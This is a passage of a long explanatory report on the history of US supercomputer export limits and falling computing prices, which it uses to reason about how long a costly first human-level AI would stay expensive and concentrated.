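For n identical processors sharing a memory, this gives:

MTOPS = R × (1/3 + W/96) × (1 + 0.75 × (n − 1))

Eight 64-bit processors, each doing 300 million operations a second, would have rated 1,875 MTOPS, and nine would have rated 2,100, so a buyer could exceed a limit of 2,000 by adding one more processor. Processors with separate memories usually counted for less, and computers joined by an ordinary office network did not count together.

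Officials could work out the rating from a specification sheet, which made it convenient for writing rules. It was a poorer guide to what a computer could do, because it did not reflect memory speed or the quality of the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) point out in *High-Performance Computing* that a better compiler could double a program's speed on the same hardware. Slow memory could also leave fast processors idle.

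### How the limit rose

An expert group had already called fixed speed limits obsolete in an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). By 1993 workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, were exceeding the 195 MTOPS limit. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics that February, an employee asked him to raise the limit because her company's products now counted as supercomputers. An executive at Sun Microsystems, another maker, told Congress that its products lasted only 18 months on average, so a long licence review could outlast the product.

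The Clinton administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but adopted 1,500 in February 1994. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart say this figure came out of talks with Japan, while Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and both explanations could be true.

In October 1995 the administration divided the world into four tiers for computer exports. Close allies, in Tier 1, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 covered most of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, where buyers needed a licence only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Iran, Iraq and the other countries in Tier 4 could buy almost nothing.

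| Date | Limit | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military; 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
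| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Tier 3 |

The dates from 1999 to 2002 are announcement dates. Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months. The 2006 limit is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it used a new measure that counted only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and gave more weight to Cray-type processors.

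### Controlling the users

Limits on exporting computers do not cover foreign scientists who use them inside the United States. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation was paying for supercomputer centres at several American universities, and officials in the Reagan administration wanted to keep students and visiting scholars from the Soviet bloc from using the machines. Universities objected to policing their own students and guests, particularly when the research was not secret.

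The government also restricted how supercomputers could be used once it allowed them abroad. By the early 1990s, its safeguards plan for machines of 195 MTOPS or more barred people of certain nationalities from the computer room. The plan limited who got passwords and which programs they could run, and it banned connections to networks or remote terminals. Someone had to inspect the usage logs every day.

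In the 1994 chapter, Goodman and colleagues suggest that the safest arrangement was to keep the computer in the United States or another NATO country and let foreign scientists use it there or remotely. The scientists could not take the machine apart, and its owner could end their access in a crisis. But it was hard to tell what they were using it for, because logs record which programs ran and for how long, but not what problem someone was trying to solve.

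### India's Crays and the PARAM

India's weather service installed a Cray X-MP in 1986, under safeguards that barred most other Indian scientists from using it. The safeguards seem to have worked. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a Times of India report that scientists wanted the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but did not get access.

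The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore then agreed to buy another Cray for $10 million. Cray built the machine around 1990, but officials in the Bush administration argued for two years over how to keep India from using it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. India pulled out in December 1992. In March 1993 the computer was still in Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where the company used it to test spare parts. Its technology was 11 years old, and nobody else wanted it.

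By then India had the PARAM. The government had put $10 million, the price of the Cray, into building its own supercomputers, and its engineers succeeded within three years. They had no factory that could make advanced chips, so they linked as many as 256 processors that anyone could buy, mainly Intel's i860 and the transputer, a British chip designed to connect easily to other transputers. A PARAM cost about $350,000. The first 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

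Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, said that India's need to develop its own machine "vindicates our policy". He argued that being able to make a pistol did not entitle anyone to buy an assault rifle. Other supporters of controls told Johnston that the delay had held back India's secret nuclear weapons work. They added that Cray had not lost the sale to a foreign competitor, because India could not have bought an equivalent machine elsewhere.

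The industry thought it had lost a sale without India being denied anything. Cray's director of trade affairs said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. The PARAM had other buyers, and India could now use its own machines in its nuclear programme without anyone inspecting them.

The dates only partly support the industry's complaint. Goodman and colleagues trace India's serious supercomputer efforts to the late 1980s, before the Bangalore sale collapsed. The cost of foreign machines and the restrictions on their use, including those on the weather service's Cray, probably did more to start the PARAM than the final delay did.

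The PARAM was also less of a substitute for a Cray than its speed suggested. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. That figure seems to compare peak speeds, which a program reaches only if it can keep all the processors busy. In 1995 the centre that built the PARAM still had over a hundred people writing software and adapting programs for it.

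Milhollin's side had the weaker case on nuclear weapons. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without a supercomputer. The US Energy Department studied the question again in June 1998, a month after India's next tests. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, summarises the results. The department thought India might now make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because the tests had given India new data. Before then, a shortage of test data had probably limited India's designers more than the lack of another Cray.

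### Which parts could anyone control?

Goodman and Levin's group wrote their chapter for a meeting of American and Russian scientists in December 1992. One of the Russian authors, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The group assessed how hard it would be to stop someone from getting each part of a computer, rather than rating whole computers.

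| Part | Evidence | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard processors | Over a million transputers made; tens or hundreds of such chips fit in a suitcase | No |
| Workstations | About 500,000 sold a year, with a large second-hand market | Hardly |
| Custom chips | Small numbers and few sellers | Yes |
| Complete supercomputers | Just over 300 of Cray's main models in use | Yes |
| Source code for system software | A closely held company secret | Yes, perhaps more than anything else |

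The group ranked software as the hardest thing for a rival to get, even though it is the easiest to copy. A copied program usually runs on only one type of machine, and it is nearly impossible to adapt to another without the source code (the version that programmers write and read). Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on software to make its parallel computers run efficiently. The group called the hardware "all but useless" without it.

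They proposed relaxing controls on almost any technology that had sold 100,000 units or more. For bigger computers, they wanted to build trust in stages. For example, a Russian research centre might start with a small machine under joint supervision and get more processors each year that it kept to the agreement.

### The Stanford study: a floor and a ceiling

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart at Stanford University to work out where the limit should be. The three had about three months in 1995. They reasoned that speed limits made sense only if:

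- some important military problems could not be solved properly without very fast computers
- countries that worried the United States had the skills to work on those problems
- the United States could actually control the computers

They looked for a range of speeds that met these conditions. The floor was the speed that a country of concern could get anyway, either by building a computer itself or by obtaining a Western model too common to track. They then looked for the least demanding military applications that needed a machine faster than the floor, because a limit set above the speed they needed would let the country run those applications.

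To estimate what an application needed, they interviewed the people who worked on it and asked them what was the slowest computer that would still do the job. This is often much slower than the computer in use, because engineers take the best machine they can get. The designers of the F-22 fighter used a supercomputer, but could have managed with a slower computer. The speed needed also depended on how soon the results were required. Missile detection needs an answer within seconds or minutes, while an aircraft designer can often wait overnight.

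For the floor, they considered a computer's speed and size, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the maker had sold and through whom, and the price of the smallest version. They assumed that a popular model would become uncontrollable about two years after its launch, because by then the first buyers would be replacing it and the maker would no longer know where the old machines went.

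The estimated floor for export limits was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. One group of military applications required at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another required at least about 10,000 and included detailed weather forecasts for military operations, the design of underwater listening equipment and defence against anti-ship missiles.

This left room for a limit, but only for a short time. They expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000. By their forecast, the civilian limit of 7,000 that took effect in January 1996 would be out of date within about two years. They recommended a review at least every twelve months, but the next revision did not come until 1999. They also suspected that most military applications already ran, or soon would, on computers whose export could not be controlled.

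Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. GAO notes that they supported rating each computer at the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, instead of its speed when it left the factory. This would have stopped a buyer from getting a machine just under the limit and adding processors later.

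### The Russian weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules let exporters decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. That autumn Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for licences to sell fast computers to Russia's atomic energy ministry, and the US government refused. The Russians said they needed the computers to keep their existing nuclear weapons safe and reliable without testing them. American critics feared the Russians would use the computers to design new weapons.

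In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had several American supercomputers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence, and they had gone to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times as fast as any previous computer in Russia. Press reports put their rating at about 4,500 MTOPS, over twice the limit for a military buyer.

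The head of Silicon Graphics said the Russians had told the company the computers were for environmental science. He admitted "serious judgmental errors" but said nobody at the company had recognised the laboratory under its official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. Johnston notes that the Commerce Department's directory and the institute's website both listed it as a nuclear weapons design centre. Milhollin told Congress that the United States would probably never have known about the purchase if Mikhailov had not bragged about it.

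In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export laws and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

The laboratories may not have gained much. The Energy Department's 1998 study found that faster computers would help Russia less than China, because Russia had so much experience from its own nuclear tests. The computers could still make the Russians more confident that their old weapons would work.

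Sales to China caused a similar dispute. Johnston cites a 1997 report that China had obtained hundreds of American computers above the limit by buying machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and adding processor boards. GAO asked government agencies about illegal upgrades in 1998, and they had no evidence of any. This is not very reassuring, because a Senate subcommittee had found that nobody had inspected any of the supercomputers exported to China.

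In November 1997 Congress returned some of the decision to the government by requiring exporters to notify it before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Five agencies had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on such machines after delivery.

The new law had gaps as well. According to *Concerns Over High Performance*, part of a congressional report on China, Defense Department analysts warned that a buyer could declare one computer and later add processors too slow to need declaring. Inspectors could also confirm a computer's location much more easily than its use. Energy Department staff told GAO that hiding the use was easy and that the inspectors had no computer training.

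### GAO against the Stanford study

GAO had two main criticisms of the 1996 decision. First, the Stanford study had not shown with data that computers below its floor were uncontrollable. It put the point where tracking became hard somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines, but did not estimate what tracking them would cost. Second, it had examined what the American military did with fast computers, but not what China or India could do with them. Goodman answered that the government did not collect this information systematically.

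GAO had good reason to criticise the officials who used the study, because they could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to. Meanwhile, the number of export licences for fast computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

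The argument about availability is harder to settle because the two sides asked different questions. GAO asked whether a tier 3 country could get such a computer without restrictions from somewhere other than the United States. It found that American companies dominated the market and that Japan and Germany had controls like the American ones. Russia had apparently never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and India's were thought to be about that fast. GAO therefore concluded that faster computers were not readily available to tier 3 countries from foreign sources.

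Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart asked whether the United States could keep track of the computers its own companies sold. Some of GAO's evidence suggests it could not. One company had listed "resale" as the purpose of several overseas sales, and others reported dealers as the final users. Foreign officials said they did not enforce American rules on reselling unlicensed machines. The American government could therefore have little idea where computers ended up, even when American companies had almost the whole market.

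The Commerce Department defended the decision on different grounds, calling the old policy "a relic of the Cold War" and saying that computers were not the main thing holding back other countries' weapons. GAO asked for the research behind this claim, but Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. The Energy Department's findings give the claim some support for new nuclear powers, which could design simple bombs on personal computers. They give it less support for China, which the Energy Department thought would gain most from faster computers, particularly under a test ban.

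### Clusters

All these limits applied to single computers. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to work on one problem. In the early 1990s, IBM was already advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP at Livermore. The necessary software was easy to get, since Oak Ridge, another US government laboratory, had written one of the main programs and put it in the public domain.

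How well a cluster works depends on the problem. In a Monte Carlo calculation, each computer can follow its own neutrons and report the totals at the end, so a slow network hardly matters. A step-by-step model of an explosion is harder to divide because each computer needs its neighbours' results before it can continue, so a slow network leaves the processors waiting. A cluster could therefore have the same rating as a supercomputer but run some jobs more slowly.

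Even so, clusters undermined the whole approach. Every computer in a cluster could be below the limit, and the formula did not add together the performance of computers on an ordinary network. Lowering the limit would have helped only if the government had been willing to control office computers. In a later report with the same main title, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO called the system "ineffective" because it could not stop countries from linking computers that needed no licence.

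The US government roughly tripled the export limit in January 2001. LinuxSecurity's *GAO Knocks Computer Export Controls* quotes GAO's complaint that officials had not considered all the military uses of computers at the new speed. GAO also called a later increase "analytically weak", according to IT World Canada. Officials had expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be widely available, but only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had one.

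GAO criticised each increase in the limits, even though it also said that the limits did not work. It wanted the government to find out what other countries could do with the computers before deciding what to control. The Stanford study had recommended the same research in 1995.

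## Price and access statistics: how long exclusive access lasted

The US government kept raising its limits on computer exports because ordinary machines kept reaching them. Price statistics show how long ordinary machines took to match a particular machine. They are a poor guide to who had the fastest machine at a given time, and lists of owners are much better for that.

### The price of a fixed job

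*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007), compares 253 devices, from the abacus to 2006 desktop computers. Nordhaus measured their speed against a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds. His cost per computation includes the machine's cost, spread over its working life, and estimated running costs.

The last column of the table applies his prices to a year's work by 25 people with desk calculators, as many as the Los Alamos group had in 1944. Each person is assumed to work 2,000 hours at the speed of a typical calculating machine of 1900–39, about 18 times as fast as working by hand.

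| Period | Median cost of a million computations (2006 dollars) | Cost of the 25-person job |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–39 | $92 | $290,000 |
| 1940s | $26 | $82,000 |
| 1950s | $0.76 | $2,400 |
| 1960s | $0.034 | $110 |
| 1970s | $0.0006 | $1.90 |
| 1980s | $0.00005 | $0.15 |
| 1990s | $0.00000002 | Less than a hundredth of a cent |

Nordhaus's own table has $76 for the 1950s, but this must be a misprint, because his growth rates only work with 76 cents.

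Before the Second World War, computing became cheaper by a few per cent a year. The trend changed in about 1944. From 1945 to 1980 the cost fell by a factor of about 1.45 a year, and after 1980 by about 1.9. At the first rate a price takes 12 years to fall a hundredfold, and at the second it takes seven. (Nordhaus gives the rates in logarithmic form, as 37 and 64 per cent.)

These are prices per computation, but nobody in the 1950s could buy just $2,400 worth. A user had to pay for a whole machine or know someone who would share one. The minimum price of access fell much more slowly than the price of a computation.

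The rate of price decline also depends on what one measures. From 1969 to 2004, the official US price index for computers fell by a factor of about 1.26 a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's index fell by a factor of about 1.66 a year over almost the same period. He thinks this is partly because computers now do much more than compute. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop.

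### From Los Alamos to the desktop

The Cray-1 had a peak speed of 160 million floating-point operations a second. According to HumanProgress, a website that collects long-run economic data, the price of a billion operations a second fell from $18.7 million in 1984 to $640 in 2000. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year, the same as Nordhaus's rate. If it fell steadily, matching the Cray-1's speed cost $3 million in 1984, about $3,000 (the price of a good desktop computer) around 1995, and $100 in 2000.

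Two other figures support a date in the 1990s. By 1993, engineers' workstations were already passing the export limit of 195 MTOPS, which was slightly above the Cray-1's speed. By Nordhaus's rough conversion, the Cray-1 was about twice as fast as the median 1990s computer in his data and a tenth as fast as the median computer of 2000–06. So a desktop computer probably matched the Cray-1 between 16 and 20 years after Los Alamos got one. This compares only peak speeds, and a desktop with slower memory would have run many scientific programs more slowly.

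Many people could use a Cray-1, or something as fast, long before they could own one:

| Date | New users | Years after Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| By 1977 | Los Alamos | – |
| February 1978 | Atmospheric scientists, through the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) | About 1 |
| 1981–82 | The first American campuses | 4–5 |
| From 1985 | American academics in most fields, through new national centres | About 8 |
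| About 1993 | Engineers with workstations | About 16 |
| About 1995 | Buyers of desktop computers | About 18 |

By the time the workstations caught up, the fastest computer in the world was about 370 times as fast as a Cray-1.

### Who had the fastest machines in 1982

American academics waited a long time for access, and their complaints left a good record of it. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a panel led by Peter Lax, a mathematician at New York University. Its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax 1982) dates the problem to the early 1970s. The foundation ended its university computing programme in 1972, and at about the same time IBM, under pressure from the Justice Department and competitors, stopped giving universities generous discounts. No American campus ever had a CDC 7600, the most advanced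 scientific computer of the early 1970s, although researchers at several foreign universities could use one.

An appendix to the report lists the owners of the fastest class of computer, mainly the Cray-1 and Control Data's Cyber 205. The list is partial and includes machines on order.

| Owner | Machines |
|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons laboratories (weapons research) | 11 |
| Other US government and government-funded centres | 15 |
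| US companies | 12 |
| US universities | 4 |
| Britain | 7 |
| West Germany | 6 |
| France | 4 |
| Japan | 2 |

The United States had 42 of the 61 machines, but its universities had only four of those. Universities had about six of the 19 machines abroad. Oil companies had five of the American machines and three other firms sold time on theirs, so secrecy was not the main barrier by this time. The French atomic energy commission, which could not get a CDC 6600 for its weapons division in the 1960s, is also listed with a Cray-1.

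In "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities", Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, wrote that astrophysicists who needed a large computer had first moved to the weapons laboratories, where many became employees. More recently they had started going to the Max Planck Institute near Munich, which used its American-made Cray-1 for physics and astrophysics instead of weapons. Even some weapons laboratory staff found it easier to get computer time for astrophysics in Germany than at home.

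A visitor might have a few days or a few months at such a centre. Smarr described people working 100 hours a week, too busy to think about a result before starting the next run. He quoted a rule, attributed to Edward Teller, that the hardest problems in science need at least 100 hours on the fastest computer available. Hardly any centre in the world would give a visitor that much Cray time in a year.

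Smarr was trying to get a supercomputer for Illinois, and he called most of his evidence anecdotal. He gave no figures for his prediction that Germany and Japan would soon lead in computational astrophysics. But the list of owners supports his main claim that a country could have more than two-thirds of the world's supercomputers while many of its scientists had to go abroad to use one.

More machines alone would not have solved the problem. The panel found that some supercomputers were underused while leading scientists were asking for time. Commercial firms also sold time, but academics had little money for it, and computer networks were poor. Kenneth Wiberg, a chemist at Yale, reported after visiting Japan that no American university could match the computing power available to chemists there, but that most of them had not yet realised what they could do with it.

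The report had results quickly. By 1985 the National Science Foundation had chosen four universities, Princeton, Cornell, Illinois and the University of California at San Diego, to run supercomputer centres. Time put the grant at $200 million and said the centres would form the core of a network connecting some 30 other schools. Smarr took charge of the Illinois centre. Lytel (1985), in *Megabucks for megaflops*, reported that Cornell planned a machine 40 times as fast as anything then available. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in the foreword to *Supercomputers* (1986), written for Congress, that federal programmes had expanded markedly over the previous two years.

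*Retrospective on the Lax Report* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025) finds that access has broadened in the four decades since the report, but gaps remain in training, scientific software maintenance and hardware designed for science.

A political decision therefore gave the American academics access about ten years before desktop computers would have given them a Cray-1's speed. It also gave them time on machines close to the fastest of the day, which falling prices could not.

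### The frontier after 1993

Since June 1993 the Top500 list has ranked the fastest publicly known computers in the world. The first machine to top it, at Los Alamos, did 59.7 billion operations a second. The leader in November 2006, at Livermore, did 280,600 billion, 4,700 times as many. In between, the top place alternated between American weapons laboratories and Japanese research centres and universities. The list may leave out secret machines that belonged to codebreaking agencies.

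The top speed grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year over this period, while the price of computing fell by about the same factor. If these two rates are equal, the price of the fastest machine stays the same. In practice, the prices of leading machines rose. Los Alamos's Cray-1 cost about $7.5 million. In 2002 the list price of Blue Horizon, which Nordhaus calls IBM's stock supercomputer, was $50 million. Consumer prices roughly tripled between the two dates, so the real price more than doubled.

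Supercomputers did less computing per dollar than desktops. Blue Horizon cost about 34 times as much per operation as a 2004 Dell desktop. Its buyers were paying for a machine that could do a huge number of operations together on one problem, which a warehouse full of separate desktops could not do.

The fastest supercomputer of 2006 was about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer in Nordhaus's data. If prices fell by a factor of 1.9 a year, desktops would take 17 years to close that gap, about as long as they took to match the Cray-1. It has probably taken longer, because the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, though still rapidly (Coyle and Hampton, 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*).

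### How fast AI prices have fallen

By some measures, AI prices have fallen much faster than computer prices ever did. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a standard test, using six tests and many scores. The median price fell by a factor of 50 a year, with a range from 9 to 900.

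OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and answered 33 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered 53 per cent correctly and cost 12 cents per million tokens.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fell much more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, for three reasons. It measures the price of running a whole test instead of the price per token, because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer. Its data start in April 2024, so they miss the steep price cuts of the first years. It also includes many more models for each test.

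| Measure | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| A computation (Nordhaus) | 1945–80 | 1.45 times |
| A computation (Nordhaus) | After 1980 | 1.9 times |
| A token, at a fixed test score (Epoch AI) | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 times (median) |
| A whole test, at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to late 2025 | 5–10 times |

Epoch AI checked its result against the cost of running whole tests for six of its trends and found broadly similar falls. But it left out reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering and are now among the most capable. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is a better guide to what a piece of work costs.

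Even that estimate is an average over very different cases. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores on the science questions, but by a factor of only 1.7 for the lowest. For a test of software engineering, there were too few data to rule out zero progress. Better methods account for a fall of about a factor of 3 a year. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, and competition can lower prices only until sellers have no profit left.

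The drop in price for a fixed benchmark score probably also overstates how fast overall ability gets cheaper. A small model can match GPT-4 on science questions without matching it at everything else, and developers sometimes train on material similar to the tests. Nobody has a price series for matching everything GPT-4 could do, but it would fall more slowly.

A newer study, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that the rate varied by tier. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years, a 1.9-fold fall per year, and that of mid-range models halved every 1.55 years. These rates are much closer to the historical ones, probably because the models in each tier also improved, so buyers got better models as well as lower prices. The price of the most expensive models did not fall steadily. Du attributes this to reasoning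 models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as the others.

### When a costly AI would match a wage

Suppose that the first human-level AI costs 100 times as much as the person who could do the same work. The time until it costs the same as the person is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

| Yearly fall in price | Gap of 10 times | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
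| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 1.9 times | 3.6 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |

How fast the price falls matters more than the starting price. If prices fall tenfold each year, a system that starts out ten times as expensive reaches parity only one year later. At the rate of early computing, a 100-fold price gap would have taken more than a decade to close.

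The faster rates seem more likely for a new human-level system, because prices have fallen fastest for the highest levels of performance. The first model to reach a new level is often inefficient, which leaves a lot of room for savings. But two years is a rough estimate, since all the AI figures come from short periods and narrow tests. A shortage of chips could also keep the price up even if each task needed less computing.

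Access would still be concentrated when the system's price fell to match a human wage, because an organisation that could afford one copy at the start could by then get 100 for the same money.

### Why the frontier stays expensive

A price series tracks the price of something fixed, such as a million additions or a particular test score, while people at the frontier keep moving on to harder problems. Nordhaus gives the example of calculations in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. By 2000 they were part of a standard set of programs for testing computers. The engineer who devised one of the main speed measures in 1966 would never have thought of including them, and no price series from that year could have done so, because no computer could then do them at any price.

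NCAR, for example, stayed near the frontier by installing a CDC 3600 in 1963, a 6600 in 1965, a 7600 in 1971 and a Cray-1 in 1978. The Cray-1 was 75 times as fast as the 3600. NCAR's managers said each new generation let scientists study problems they could not have tackled before. A university that bought a second-hand 3600 in 1971 would have got a bargain, but it could not have done the research that NCAR could do on its new 7600.

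AI seems to be following the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching any given score on the tests they studied had fallen steeply, but the cost of running the tests had stayed the same or risen. Developers had spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. Running the software engineering test on some models cost thousands of dollars, which the researchers note can be too much for a small academic group.

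Gundlach and colleagues describe the gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones as a few months, and Edwards and Emberson put it at about four months in May 2026. Developers can expect secrecy to protect a new level of ability for about that long, which is much shorter than the year or so that NCAR waited for a Cray-1. But if prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a user who can spend only a hundredth as much on each task as the leaders is still two to three years behind them, even if every model is public.

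## Arguments by analogy: what carries over to costly human-level AI

The case for expecting the first human-level AI to be expensive comes mostly from Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). When he wrote it, the leading AI companies were reportedly getting disappointing results from ever larger training runs, but they were doing better by letting models use more computing on each task. Ord asked what would follow if most further progress came this way.

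### Ord's argument

1. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing, or by letting it use more computing on each task. As a rough guide, Ord treats ten times as much inference compute as worth five times as much training.
2. Training takes a vast number of chips, and when it ends the company can use the same chips to run the model. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies at once.
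3. If each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Millions become tens of thousands.
4. Each copy also costs up to 100 times as much to run. A system that would have been far cheaper than a human worker could turn out to be more expensive.
5. Customers who pay for more inference get better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times its usual subscription for the version that used the most.

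Cutting two million copies to 20,000 would still leave about twice as many copies as there were people in British codebreaking in early 1945, and one company could put all the copies to work on the same problem.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Ord put the argument in terms of wages. If transformative AI needs 10,000 times as much training as GPT-4 had, and developers get the same improvement from inference instead, work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. At that price, the AI might not change much at first. New groups of users would adopt it as the price fell, so it would spread gradually instead of reaching everyone at release.

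Ord's figures roughly support the factor of 10,000. By his rule of thumb, replacing a tenfold increase in training takes about 27 times as much inference. But a model with ten times the training is usually larger and costs about three times as much to run, so using more inference instead costs about 8.5 times as much as running the larger model. Four such steps multiply the cost by about 5,000. The estimate's weak point is that four steps also require over 500,000 times as much inference on each task, and Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few factors of ten.

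Ord was more cautious in the version he wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI eight months later, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He now said that high running costs only "somewhat" reduce the importance of protecting a company's models from theft, and he made an exception for thieves who want help with only a few tasks, such as making a biological weapon. They could afford a lot of inference on each task, so more models would be good enough. In a footnote, he suggests that the AI might be slower instead of less numerous. Amodei expected it to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so slowing it by a factor of 100 would bring it down to between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

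### Would it cost more than a person?

Running costs can rise a long way and still stay below wages. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by Ord, examines how close the two had come, using a chart from METR to work out hourly rates for models released by 2025. METR is an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. The hours are those a human software engineer would need for the task, however long the AI takes.

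| Worker | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | About the same |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

The models were cheap on work well within their ability but much more expensive on work near its limit, where they also failed about half the time. This supports Ord's argument, because the first human-level AI would work near its limit on the jobs where people most wanted it. But Ord had only a few models to go on, and he suspected that the chart's figures for OpenAI's prices were several times too high. If the true prices were a third of those shown, o3 at its most expensive would have cost about as much as the engineer.

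A rising bill also doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming less competitive with people, because longer tasks cost more in wages too. If tasks become three times as long and the AI bill for each one triples, AI costs the same fraction of a person's wages as before. Ord accepts this, but thinks he has moderate evidence that AI's hourly rate is rising too.

METR (2026) has since tried a more direct comparison, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two regular contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make the training 1 per cent faster. It then spent more than $10,000 on AI agents working on the same problem to find the budget above which people were better value. That budget was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. When METR rechecked the results, it found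 that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make progress, but they soon stopped finding improvements, while people could keep going.

On this evidence, AI may not become cheaper than a person on any single date. It is already cheaper for some small tasks and more expensive for large ones, and the boundary moves with each model. METR's result comes from one contest, and METR calls its estimate of human costs highly uncertain.

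### How long would it stay expensive?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) grants that a new level of AI ability may be expensive at first, but argues that it will not stay expensive. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million for the same result. Because its tokens cost more, the total cost fell by only a factor of three. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers plausible, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

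Ord expects the pressure on costs to continue because improving reasoning models through training takes so much computation. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that it typically takes 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If so, companies will soon find it impractical to improve models through more training and will have to keep spending more on each task. Epoch AI thinks the data are too limited to support this conclusion. The main source is a chart that OpenAI published without numbers on one axis, and better training methods may have changed the ratio since.

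Epoch AI and Ord disagree less than they seem to, since both expect a period when human-level AI is expensive. Epoch AI agrees that models below a certain size may be too small to be generally capable, which would stop prices falling at some point. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he did not think the system would stay expensive forever, but that nobody knows how far its price can fall. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the expensive period would last a few years, while Ord thinks it could last until someone makes a breakthrough.

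### A costly model might never go on sale

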